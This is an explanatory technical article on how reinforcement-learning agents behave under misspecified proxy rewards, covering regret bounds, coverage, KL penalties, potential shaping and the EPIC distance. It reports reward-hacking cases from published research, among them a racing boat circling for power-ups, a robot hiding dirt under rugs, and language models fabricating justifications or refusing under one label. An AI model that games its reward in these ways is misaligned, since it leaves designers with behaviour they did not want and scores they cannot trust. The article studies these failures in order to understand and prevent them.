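# How trained agents behave when their reward function is slightly wrong or only approximately shared

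## Intended rewards, trained policies and shared objectives

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function gives its behaviour a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

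The reward function is almost always an approximation. A city that wants shorter commutes may only be able to measure how fast cars move. Often the approximation does little harm, but sometimes the agent does something that the people who wrote the reward would not have accepted. The size of the error can be a poor predictor of which will happen. A related problem arises when people or programs work together, because their goals may differ slightly, or they may share a goal without everyone knowing it.

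### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on s and a. In a driving simulator, the state consists of the positions and speeds of the cars, and the action is an acceleration. For a language model, theorists often treat the prompt as the state and the whole reply as one action. Training changes only the policy π, which gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state.

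A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to every state and action. Rewards arrive over many steps, so there has to be a rule for adding them up. The usual rule relies on a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, and multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ to the power t. The expected return of a policy, also known as its value, is then, in the form that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use:

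J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is an average over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights on the steps add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the reward per step. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) leave that factor out. This does not affect the ranking of policies, but it makes their returns a hundred times larger when γ = 0.99, which matters when comparing error bounds across papers.

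A policy's regret is the highest return any policy could earn under the reward the designers intend, minus that policy's own return under the same reward.

The occupancy measure μ of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

Its entries add up to 1. The return has a very simple form in terms of μ. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of the probability of being at that pair at step t times R(s, a). Multiply by the weight of step t, add over all steps, and collect the terms for each pair. R(s, a) is the same at every step, so it comes out as a common factor, and what remains beside it is exactly μ(s, a). Hence

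J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

The value of a policy is therefore linear in its occupancy measure, and an error in the reward changes the policy's apparent value in proportion to the discounted time the policy spends where the error is. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a warehouse robot sorts parcels in the first step and recharges in every later one, its occupancy measure puts 0.1 on sorting and 0.9 on recharging. If sorting is worth 1 and recharging 0.2, the policy's value is 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28. A policy that sorted in every step would earn 1, so the robot's regret is 0.72. If the specified reward for recharging is 0.1 too high, the policy's apparent value rises by 0.09, while the same error in the reward for sorting raises it by only 0.01.

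The value is not linear in the action probabilities. A robot that must turn left at two junctions in a row, and turns left at each with probability q, arrives with probability q². Much of the theory therefore uses occupancy measures instead. Karwowski and colleagues explain that the occupancy measures policies can produce form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. Finding the best policy then means maximising a linear function over that solid, which is a standard linear programming problem, and at least one corner is always optimal.

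### What designers want and what they write down

The intended reward, the proxy reward and the trained policy are easy to confuse. The intended reward, which many papers call the true reward, expresses what the designers want. The proxy reward is the function the training algorithm uses, and the policy is what training produces. When training raises the proxy reward in a way that lowers the intended one, researchers call it reward hacking. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game circles endlessly to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse and colleagues cite this case before proving how hard it is to rule out reward hacking.

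Designers can approximate the same intended reward with many different proxies, and they write many of these by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually imagine some range of behaviour and choose a quantity that captures the goal within it. For example, average speed looks like a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together among ordinary human drivers. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes other errors to people's mistaken beliefs about the agent, which lead them to write a reward that would have produced the right behaviour only in the agent they imagined. Language-model training also uses hand-written rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes a weighted sum of five signals, one for the right answer and four for good habits such as effective searching. The four habit signals are added whether or not the answer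 is right, so a model has several ways to raise the total without answering correctly.

Nobody has a formula for helpfulness or tact, so developers train a neural network, called the reward model, to score answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer y to answer y′ is 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))), where r is the score, and the developers fit r to the recorded choices. Training a language model on such a score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers use an AI model as the judge instead of people. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) stress that much information is lost when the judgements of many people in many contexts are reduced to a single number,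 and that an authoritative tone or neat formatting may be enough to raise it. With an AI judge, the score approximates another model's approximation of human values and inherits that model's blind spots.

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known solution. The program seldom checks everything the designers want. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that unit tests are inherently incomplete, and that checkers for mathematics can misread the answer and usually ignore the intermediate steps. A lucky guess can therefore earn the same reward as a sound derivation.

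*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts errors in proxy rewards into three types, which it illustrates with traffic. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. For example, a city may care about both commute time and hard acceleration, which raises emissions, but the reward penalises acceleration too little. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different concept from the intended one, such as average speed instead of average commute time. An agent can raise average speed by never letting a car merge from the on-ramp, which leaves that car stuck. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too narrow a domain. For example, a city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

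Pan and colleagues built nine such proxies across four simulations: traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game. As they gave the agents more capacity or more training, the intended reward fell for five of the nine: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones, and the only scope error. Nine hand-picked proxies are not enough to show that wrong weights are milder than the other errors, and the types are not sharply separated. Their table classes the pandemic proxy that ignores political cost as ontological, for example, but one could equally describe it as giving political cost a weight of zero.

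### Why the proxy does not settle the behaviour

Even a perfect reward function does not fully determine which policy an agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following, skilfully avoiding obstacles and accumulating negative reward, although it could observe the reward it was getting. The reward function was correct, but following the bot and visiting the spheres in the right order had earned the same reward during training. Shah and colleagues explain that when two solutions fit the training data equally well, which one emerges depends on the network's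 inductive biases (the kinds of solution it tends towards) and on chance, such as its random starting values. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites a simpler case, in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin had usually been.

Language models can show the same gap. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model to behave as a blend of two characters. One answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they carried label A and refused when they carried label B; the other did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on questions with label A only. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on identical questions under label B fell from 0.40 to zero. Training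 had selected the character that answered under label A and refused under label B. Because the researchers created the split deliberately, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

Training may also never find the best policy for the proxy, so a theorem about that policy may not apply to the agent that training produces. Skalse and colleagues note that results in deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, are often highly random and well short of optimal. Shang and colleagues argue that a proxy can't be judged by its distance from the intended reward alone, because its effect also depends on the policy at the start of training and on the learning algorithm.

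The policy that training starts from is called the reference policy, and many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from it. The usual penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the actions the trained policy takes, where p is the probability the trained policy gives an action and q is the probability the reference policy gives it. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if the trained policy ever takes an action that the reference policy gives probability zero.

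### What each party knows about the other

When several parties act together, it matters both how close their rewards are and what each party knows about the others' rewards. These two factors are independent. In a team game, all players receive exactly the same reward, but they can still fail because one of them is unsure what the others want or will do. An assistance game is one extreme case, in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows.

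Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, always have lunch together at the corner café. On the way to work, each separately sees a notice that the café is closed today. Both know it, but Ana does not know that Ben knows, so she may walk to the café anyway to find him. Even if she sees him reading the notice, she cannot tell whether he knows that she knows, and he may go there to look for her. If a third colleague says "the café is closed today" while both are at the table, these doubts disappear. The closure is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists also study a weaker condition, common p-belief, in which people need only believe each level of that chain with probability at least p.

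### Four meanings of "small"

Whether two objectives are nearly the same depends on how one measures the difference, and researchers use several measures that can give very different results.

The largest error is the biggest gap between proxy and intended reward at any state and action, including those that no one has visited. It is a strong assumption that this gap is small. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

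An average error is easier to keep small and to estimate. Mean squared error is an average, and so is ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which a reward model puts the better answer first. An average depends on the data it is taken over. If the test data are spread evenly over a thousand state-action pairs and the proxy is wrong by 10 at one of them, the average absolute error is 0.01. But an agent that learns to spend all its time at that pair incurs an error of 10 at every step. Coverage is how well the test data represent the state-action pairs the trained policy will visit.

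Correlation measures only whether the two rewards rise and fall together, so a proxy that is double the intended reward has a correlation of 1, even though its largest error may be huge. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) emphasise in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this places no limit on the error anywhere else. In practice, Pan and colleagues observed reward hacking even when the two rewards had a strong positive correlation.

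Parties differ in belief when they assign different probabilities to what the others want, know or will do. This difference can be large even when every measure of reward error is zero. For example, Ana and Ben can want exactly the same lunch but assign different probabilities to what each of them will do.

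## What a small error in the reward does to the best policy

If the proxy reward is close to the intended reward at every state and action, including those that never came up in testing, then the best policy for the proxy is also nearly the best for the intended reward. This result has a short proof and holds for any Markov decision process. It limits only how much value the agent loses, so the agent's behaviour may still change completely. The guarantee does not hold if the error is small only on average.

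### The basic guarantee

Suppose the intended reward R and the proxy R̂ differ by at most e at every state and action. Bounds of this kind usually refer to total discounted reward, without the factor 1 − γ in J, so the values and regrets below are totals, with V(π, R) = J(π, R) / (1 − γ).

Take any fixed policy and score it under both rewards. It visits the same states and takes the same actions either way, so only the scores differ. At step t they differ by at most e, which the discount shrinks to γ to the power t times e. Adding up the steps gives

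|V(π, R̂) − V(π, R)| ≤ e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ).

Now let π* be the best policy for the intended reward and π̂ the best policy for the proxy. The regret of π̂ is V(π*, R) − V(π̂, R). Adding and subtracting the proxy values of both policies splits it into three parts:

regret = [V(π*, R) − V(π*, R̂)] + [V(π*, R̂) − V(π̂, R̂)] + [V(π̂, R̂) − V(π̂, R)].

The first and last brackets each compare one policy's value under the two rewards, so each is at most e / (1 − γ). The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no policy beats π̂ under the proxy. Therefore

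regret ≤ 2e / (1 − γ).

If training stops short of the best proxy value by η, the middle bracket can be as large as η, so the regret is at most 2e / (1 − γ) + η.

The factor of 2 in this bound is necessary. Suppose one action is worth 1 at every step and another is worth 1 − 2e, and the proxy gives both 1 − e. The proxy is off by only e on each action, but an agent that maximizes it may choose the worse one and lose 2e at every step. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) appears only because the bound is on the total discounted reward. Per step, the loss is at most 2e whatever the discount.

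*Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) traces the question of how a policy designed for an approximate model performs in the real one back to work by Fox in 1971. Its theorems use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and also allow for errors in how the environment is modelled. When the environment is modelled correctly and the largest cost error is e, the paper's bound reduces to 2e / (1 − γ).

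They also point out that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which policy is best. So before measuring e, we can scale and shift the intended reward to fit the proxy as closely as possible, then divide the resulting bound by the multiplier. A proxy that is twice the intended reward plus one then has a regret bound of zero. Other ways of measuring the distance between two rewards build on the same observation.

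### An example with three routines

Suppose an agent chooses one of three routines, A, B or C, at each step. The choice doesn't affect what is available later, and γ = 0.9.

| Routine | Intended reward | Proxy reward | Size of error | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 49.5% |
| B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 49.5% |
| C | −1.00 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 1% |

First suppose that only A and B are available. The largest error is 0.04, so the regret can be at most 2 × 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.8. The proxy reward is slightly higher for B, so the agent runs B forever. This earns 9.5 in intended reward, while running A forever would earn 10, so the regret is 0.5. The three brackets in the proof are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4.

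Once C is available, the agent runs it forever because the proxy ranks it first. It earns −10, a regret of 20. This doesn't contradict the theorem. The largest error is now 2.20, so the theorem allows a regret of up to 44. That bound is useless here because it exceeds the gap between the best and worst policies.

Developers who checked the proxy against their data might see little cause for concern. The average error is 0.495 × 0.03 + 0.495 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 2.20, or about 0.057, not much more than the 0.04 at which the agent was safe when C was unavailable. If they used this average as e in the formula, they would expect a regret of at most 1.13, but the actual regret is nearly eighteen times that.

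The direction of the error also matters. If the proxy had undervalued C by 2.20, scoring it at −3.20, the average error would be the same, but the agent would have ignored C and lost only 0.5.

### Why the best action can jump

Even with only A and B, the agent's behaviour changed completely, from always A to always B. If the proxy reward for B rises gradually from 0.90 to 1.00, the best achievable proxy value stays at 9.7 until that reward reaches 0.97, then rises smoothly to 10. The best policy doesn't change until the reward reaches 0.97, where it switches from always A to always B.

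Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, works out when this happens in general. The analysis uses the optimal action value Q*(s, a), which is the highest total reward available to an agent that takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ highest Q*(s′, a′) over the next actions a′ ].

Let D be the largest change in Q* over all states and actions when the reward changes by at most e. In the Bellman optimality equation for Q*, the reward term changes by at most e and the discounted future value by at most γD. So D ≤ e + γD, which gives D ≤ e / (1 − γ), the same bound as for the value of a fixed policy.

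The best action, however, depends on how action values compare. If one action's value in a state exceeds every other's by more than 2e / (1 − γ), an error of size e cannot change which action is best, because it lowers that action's value by at most e / (1 − γ) and raises any other's by at most the same amount. Xu proves that the best policy changes continuously with the reward wherever the best action is unique for every reward close to the given one. With finitely many actions, as when a language model chooses its next word from a fixed vocabulary, a small enough error therefore leaves the policy unchanged.

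When actions tie for best, any error in the reward, however small, can change the best policy. Xu's proof starts with two equally good actions, adds a tiny amount to the action value of the one the policy did not choose, and works backwards through the Bellman equation to find the reward that would produce these new values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ) times the tiny amount, but it makes the action with the increased value the only best one. Randomising evenly over the tied actions doesn't prevent an abrupt change in the policy. If ten actions tie and one of them gains a tiny amount of reward, its probability goes from 0.1 to 1.

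Long horizons make such jumps easier. The best action's lead is often about as large as a single step's reward, for instance when a mistake only sets the agent back one step, but the error accumulates over the whole future. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can in principle overturn a lead of almost 2.

An agent's behaviour can change abruptly with little change in value. Xu applies the theory to language models rewarded only for correct final answers, where long and short derivations of the same answer tie. A small penalty on length then makes the model switch to short ones, which is harmless and often what the developers wanted. Xu explains fabricated reasoning in a similar way, as a tie between a sound derivation and a guess with an invented justification. But designers who care about honest reasoning consider the guess much worse, so the proxy's error there is large and the bound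 2e / (1 − γ) allows a large loss. A tie can explain why a model's behaviour changes suddenly, but the change does harm only when the reward for the new behaviour has a large error.

### Average error and coverage

Since a policy's value is its occupancy measure multiplied by the reward, the gap between its proxy value and its intended value is an average of the error, weighted by where the policy spends its time:

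V(π, R̂) − V(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · [R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

Putting this into the first and last brackets of the proof gives a bound without the largest error in it. Let μ̂ be the occupancy measure of the policy that is best for the proxy, and μ* that of the policy that is best for the intended reward. Then

regret ≤ ( Σ μ̂ · [R̂ − R] + Σ μ* · [R − R̂] ) / (1 − γ).

The first sum is the average overestimate where the trained agent goes, and the second is the average underestimate where the best agent would go. The bound doesn't include errors anywhere else. In the example with C, the two sums are 2.20 and 0.03, so the bound is 22.3. This is much closer to the true regret of 20 than the earlier bound of 44.

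A stock-control example from Bozkurt and colleagues shows how much the largest error can overstate the risk. Their warehouse holds up to 500 units, and the approximate model overestimates demand and sets the cost of holding a unit at 3.8 instead of 4.0. When the warehouse is full, the holding cost is therefore wrong by 100. But the best policy for the approximate model orders only up to a stock of 2 units, so after an initial period it never holds more than that, and the holding cost is wrong by at most 0.4. At the stock levels this policy produces, a bound that tolerates larger errors in extreme states was substantially tighter than one based on the largest error.

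Developers usually can't calculate either sum, because their data come from other policies. Let d(s, a) be the share of the data at each state and action, and suppose that μ(s, a) / d(s, a) is at most K for some policy. Then that policy's average error is at most K times the average error on the data. A policy that alternates between A and B has a K of about 1, so its average error is at most about the 0.057 measured on the data. For a policy that always runs C, K is 100, and the limit rises to 5.7 per step. If C had never appeared in the data, K would be infinite and the data would put no limit on that policy's error. A low average error on past data therefore guarantees a low error only for policies that resemble the ones that produced the data.

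Squared errors give a tighter limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average error is at most the root-mean-square error on the data multiplied by the square root of 1 + χ², where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of μ / d over the policy's own visits, minus 1. For the policy that always runs C, χ² is 99 and the root-mean-square error on the data is 0.223, so the limit is 2.23, just above the true error of 2.20. Predicting the damage this way requires knowing where the agent will go.

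Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar result for proxies that correlate with the intended reward. They compare the trained policy with the reference policy instead of the best one, which helps because developers can collect data from the reference policy, while nobody has the best policy to test. If the correlation over the reference policy's visits is r > 0, then

gain in intended reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ),

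where each gain is per step and in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations before the theorem promises any real improvement. With χ² = 99, it has to rise by more than 4.3.

Correlation and average error can lead to different conclusions about the same proxy. Over the data in the table, the average error looks small, but the correlation between proxy and intended reward is about −0.96, so this theorem doesn't apply. With A and B alone, the correlation is −1, yet optimizing the proxy loses only 0.05 of intended reward per step. The correlation reflects that the proxy ranks the two routines in the wrong order, but not that they are nearly equally good.

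The same team tested trained agents in five settings: traffic control, a pandemic, insulin dosing, a small grid world and a language model. In each, the proxy correlated with the intended reward over the reference policy's behaviour. But when the researchers optimised the proxy with no penalty for moving away from that behaviour, all five agents earned less of the intended reward than the reference policy did. The insulin controller's score fell from about −73,000 to −599,000, and the language model's from 16.4 to 9.2. The language-model result is the least direct, because a larger reward model stood in for human judgement as the intended reward. The researchers didn't train a policy on this larger model for comparison because they found that an agent could hack it too.

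Learned simulators have the same weakness. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that an agent learns to visit repeatedly. They propose searching for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong, then correcting the simulator where that policy goes. This search is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the error as the reward. The same holds for errors in a reward function, since Σ μ · [R̂ − R] is a policy's value when its reward is the overestimate R̂ − R. The practical difficulty is measuring the error wherever the search leads. One can check a simulator against the real environment, but checking a reward requires somebody to judge what the agent did.

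### How randomised policies soften the jump

A KL penalty replaces the sudden switch with a gradual change. Consider a one-step problem, such as writing one reply to one prompt. Let q be the reference policy and b the weight of the penalty, so that a policy p earns its average reward minus b times its KL divergence from q. The best policy is then

p(a) = q(a) · exp(R(a)/b) / Z, where Z = Σ q(a′) · exp(R(a′)/b).

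This is because any policy earns b · log Z minus b times its KL divergence from this p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so no other policy does better.

If the reward changes by at most e, each term exp(R(a)/b) changes by a factor between exp(−e/b) and exp(e/b). Z is a weighted average of these terms, so it changes by a factor in the same range. The probability of an action changes most when its numerator and Z move in opposite directions, so it changes by a factor between exp(−2e/b) and exp(2e/b).

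In the earlier example, suppose the reference policy chooses A and B half the time each. With b = 0.5, training on the intended reward gives B a probability of 47.5%, and training on the proxy gives it 51.0%. That is an increase by a factor of 1.07, below the formula's upper bound of 1.17. With b = 0.05, the probability rises from 26.9% to 59.9%, and as b shrinks further, the switch from A to B becomes abrupt again.

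The guarantee is that penalised training on the proxy gives nearly the same result as penalised training on the intended reward. That result may still differ noticeably from the best policy. With b = 0.5, an agent trained on a perfect reward still chooses the slightly worse routine almost half the time.

Continuity also helps little when an error is large. Suppose the reference policy chooses C 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B. Training on the proxy raises the probability of C to 1.5% with b = 0.5, to 45% with b = 0.05 and to 99.8% with b = 0.02. For an error of 2.20, the factor exp(2e/b) is about 6,600 even at b = 0.5, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing there. The agent stays safe at that setting because the reference policy seldom chooses C and the proxy's advantage for C is small compared with b. More generally, whether a KL penalty limits the effect of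 large errors depends on how often extreme errors occur under the reference policy.

Xu extends the continuity result to many steps by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty for departing from a policy that chooses every action equally often. If the bonus has weight α, a reward error of at most e can shift at most e / (2α(1 − γ)) of the probability from some actions to others in any state. For A and B, with e = 0.04 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.4 when α = 0.5. When α = 0.05 it is 4, which is uninformative because the shift can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing stability this way therefore requires a fairly strong bonus, which makes the agent often take actions with lower value.

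Small shifts in each state can also add up over time. In the insulin simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that stayed close to the reference policy in every decision but tended to give slightly less insulin, because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. Over many steps, this took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Even at the best setting the researchers found, a KL penalty on actions left the intended reward at about −73,400, no better than the reference policy. Penalising the χ² divergence between occupancy measures instead raised it to −47,600, close to the −43,400 of an agent trained on the intended reward. The researchers also prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in general.

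### What the assumptions demand of a real reward model

Using the basic guarantee requires knowing e, the largest error over every state and action, which is sometimes possible. For example, suppose a heating controller loses reward for each degree between the room temperature and a target, as measured by a thermometer accurate to within half a degree. If the designers care only about temperature, e is the reward lost for half a degree.

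A language model has too many possible replies to check them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10 to the power 470 different sequences of 100 tokens. If developers sample 10,000 replies from the current model and find no serious scoring errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 of this model's replies have one. But those errors could still be very large, and further training may steer the model towards the replies that the sample missed.

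The theorem is no more useful for verifiable rewards. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its error on any reply is either 0 or 1. A single wrong solution that passes the checker makes e equal to 1. In a one-step problem the bound is then 2, even though the agent can't lose more than 1. Some errors have no limit, such as the one for the car stuck on the on-ramp, because its commute can grow indefinitely.

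Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds require some knowledge of the true model. An engineer with an accurate but slow simulation can get this knowledge by running a single step of calculation in it. But designers who trained a reward model because they couldn't write down what they wanted have no accurate version of the reward to check against.

The coverage bound replaces the largest error with an average, but it requires knowing where the trained policy will go. Developers learn this only by training it. They can then collect fresh judgements of its behaviour and measure directly how much the proxy overestimates its reward, but they have to measure again if further training changes the policy. They still don't know how much the proxy underestimates the reward along the best policy's path, so they may be able to rule out a bad outcome without knowing how much better the agent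 could have done. The bound also assumes that training comes within a known distance of the best policy for the proxy, and an agent that never tries C may not get that close.

Some methods look for signs of error in the reward instead of measuring the error. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives the reward less weight wherever several value estimates or human raters disagree among themselves. The method assumes, without proof, that the error is small where disagreement is low. That assumption fails if all the estimates and raters make the same mistake.

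## Which differences between reward functions change behaviour

A uniformly small error limits how much reward an agent can lose, but a large error doesn't necessarily cause any loss. For any reward function R, 1,000 × R ranks all policies exactly as R does, even though their values may differ greatly at every state. Conversely, 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses examples of this kind to argue against judging a learned reward by its numerical distance from the intended one.

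The second example is consistent with the uniform-error bound. An agent trained on −0.001 × R loses very little as measured by 0.001 × R, but it loses everything there was to gain. Dividing the regret by the range, which is the gap between the values of the best and worst policies under the intended reward, can capture this.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a dock. At each step there, it can wait and earn 1, or leave for the hall and earn nothing. From the hall it always continues to a desk, where it earns 20 on arrival and then stays, earning nothing more. The table compares this reward with two others, for γ = 0.9.

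| | Original reward | Reshaped reward | Higher pay for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock to dock | 1 | −4 | 1.9 |
| Dock to hall | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Hall to desk | 20 | −80 | 20 |
| Desk to desk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of waiting forever | 10 | −40 | 19 |
| Value of delivering at once | 18 | −32 | 18 |

The reshaped reward differs from the original by up to 100, so the uniform-error bound allows a regret of up to 2,000. The actual regret is zero, because the reshaped reward still ranks delivering above waiting, by the same margin of 8. The reward in the last column differs from the original by only 0.9, at a single step, but a robot trained on it waits forever and loses 8 in original reward, the largest loss possible.

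### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the rule used to produce the reshaped column in 1999. It applies to rewards that may depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a. The rule assigns each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. In the table, the potential is 50 at the dock, 100 in the hall and 0 at the desk, so the reward for the step from dock to hall increases by 0.9 × 100 − 50 = 40.

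Over a whole run, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, and every policy's value therefore falls by the average of Φ(s₀) over the starting states. No policy can influence where it starts, so all policies lose the same amount and their order stays the same. In the table, both values fall by 50.

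Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves the order. Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case of shaping, with a potential of −k / (1 − γ) everywhere. If an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the shaping terms do not fully cancel, because the term with Φ(s_T) depends on where the policy ends up. Setting the potential to zero at every possible end state fixes this.

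Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) report in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. For any addition that isn't potential shaping, there is some reward and some environment for which the old and new rewards have no optimal policy in common.

Engineers use shaping to guide an agent towards a distant goal, but it can't repair a bad proxy. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a cleaning robot on a proxy that counted the cells a sensor did not read as dirty. Shaping rewarded the robot for approaching dirt, or for approaching the bin when it was carrying dirt. After training, it scored 23 out of about 24 on the proxy, but it put two rugs over dirt and delivered nothing to the bin. The experiment used a single small layout, but the result is what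 we would expect from the theorem, because covering dirt and removing it score almost the same on this proxy, and shaping keeps them almost equal.

### The same order or only the same best policy

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, if a lift is equally likely to stop at floor 1 or floor 2, a reward of 1 for floor 1 and 0 for floor 2 is equivalent to the reverse. S′-redistribution can also change the reward arbitrarily for steps that never happen.

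Many more changes preserve only the best policies. Choose any new value ψ(s) for each state, then pick any new reward R₂ such that

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) ] = ψ(s) if action a is optimal in s under the old reward, and is less than ψ(s) otherwise.

By the Bellman equation, ψ is then the optimal value function for the new reward, and the same actions remain optimal. The other actions can fall short by any amount, so their order can change. Suppose the intended rewards for routines A, B and C are 1, 0.95 and −1, and the proxy swaps the rewards for B and C. A perfectly trained agent runs A under either reward, but if training stops early, the agent may run C instead of the nearly optimal B. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except one with a single state and two actions, has pairs of rewards that share the same best policies but order the other policies differently.

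Two reward functions that give the same ordering can still produce different agents when training includes a KL penalty. In the one-step formula, the reward appears only as R(a)/b, where b is the penalty's weight. Multiplying the reward by 10 therefore has the same effect as dividing b by 10, which lets the policy move further from the reference policy. Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for training with an entropy bonus. In that setting, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and redistribution, so scaling a reward can change the policy.

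### How EPIC compares rewards

A good measure of the difference between two reward functions should be zero when they rank policies in the same order. Mathematicians call such a measure a pseudometric because it can be zero between two different objects, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains. Gleave and colleagues designed one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

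EPIC first removes shaping by converting each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, R(s, a, s′) falls by 1, but so does the average of R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts, so the change cancels. The term with R(s′, A, S′) cancels a change in the potential of s′ in the same way. The last term removes any constant.

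The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of steps, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling. It is 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of using the best policy for the proxy is at most

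16 · K · ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the intended reward. K measures coverage. At every time step, neither the best policy for the proxy nor the best policy for the intended reward may take any step more than K times as often as that step occurs in the coverage distribution. The bound holds in any environment that satisfies this condition, including ones where nobody has trained an agent. But K can be large. With ten states, four actions and uniform coverage of all steps, it can reach 400, so the distance has to be tiny before the bound rules much out.

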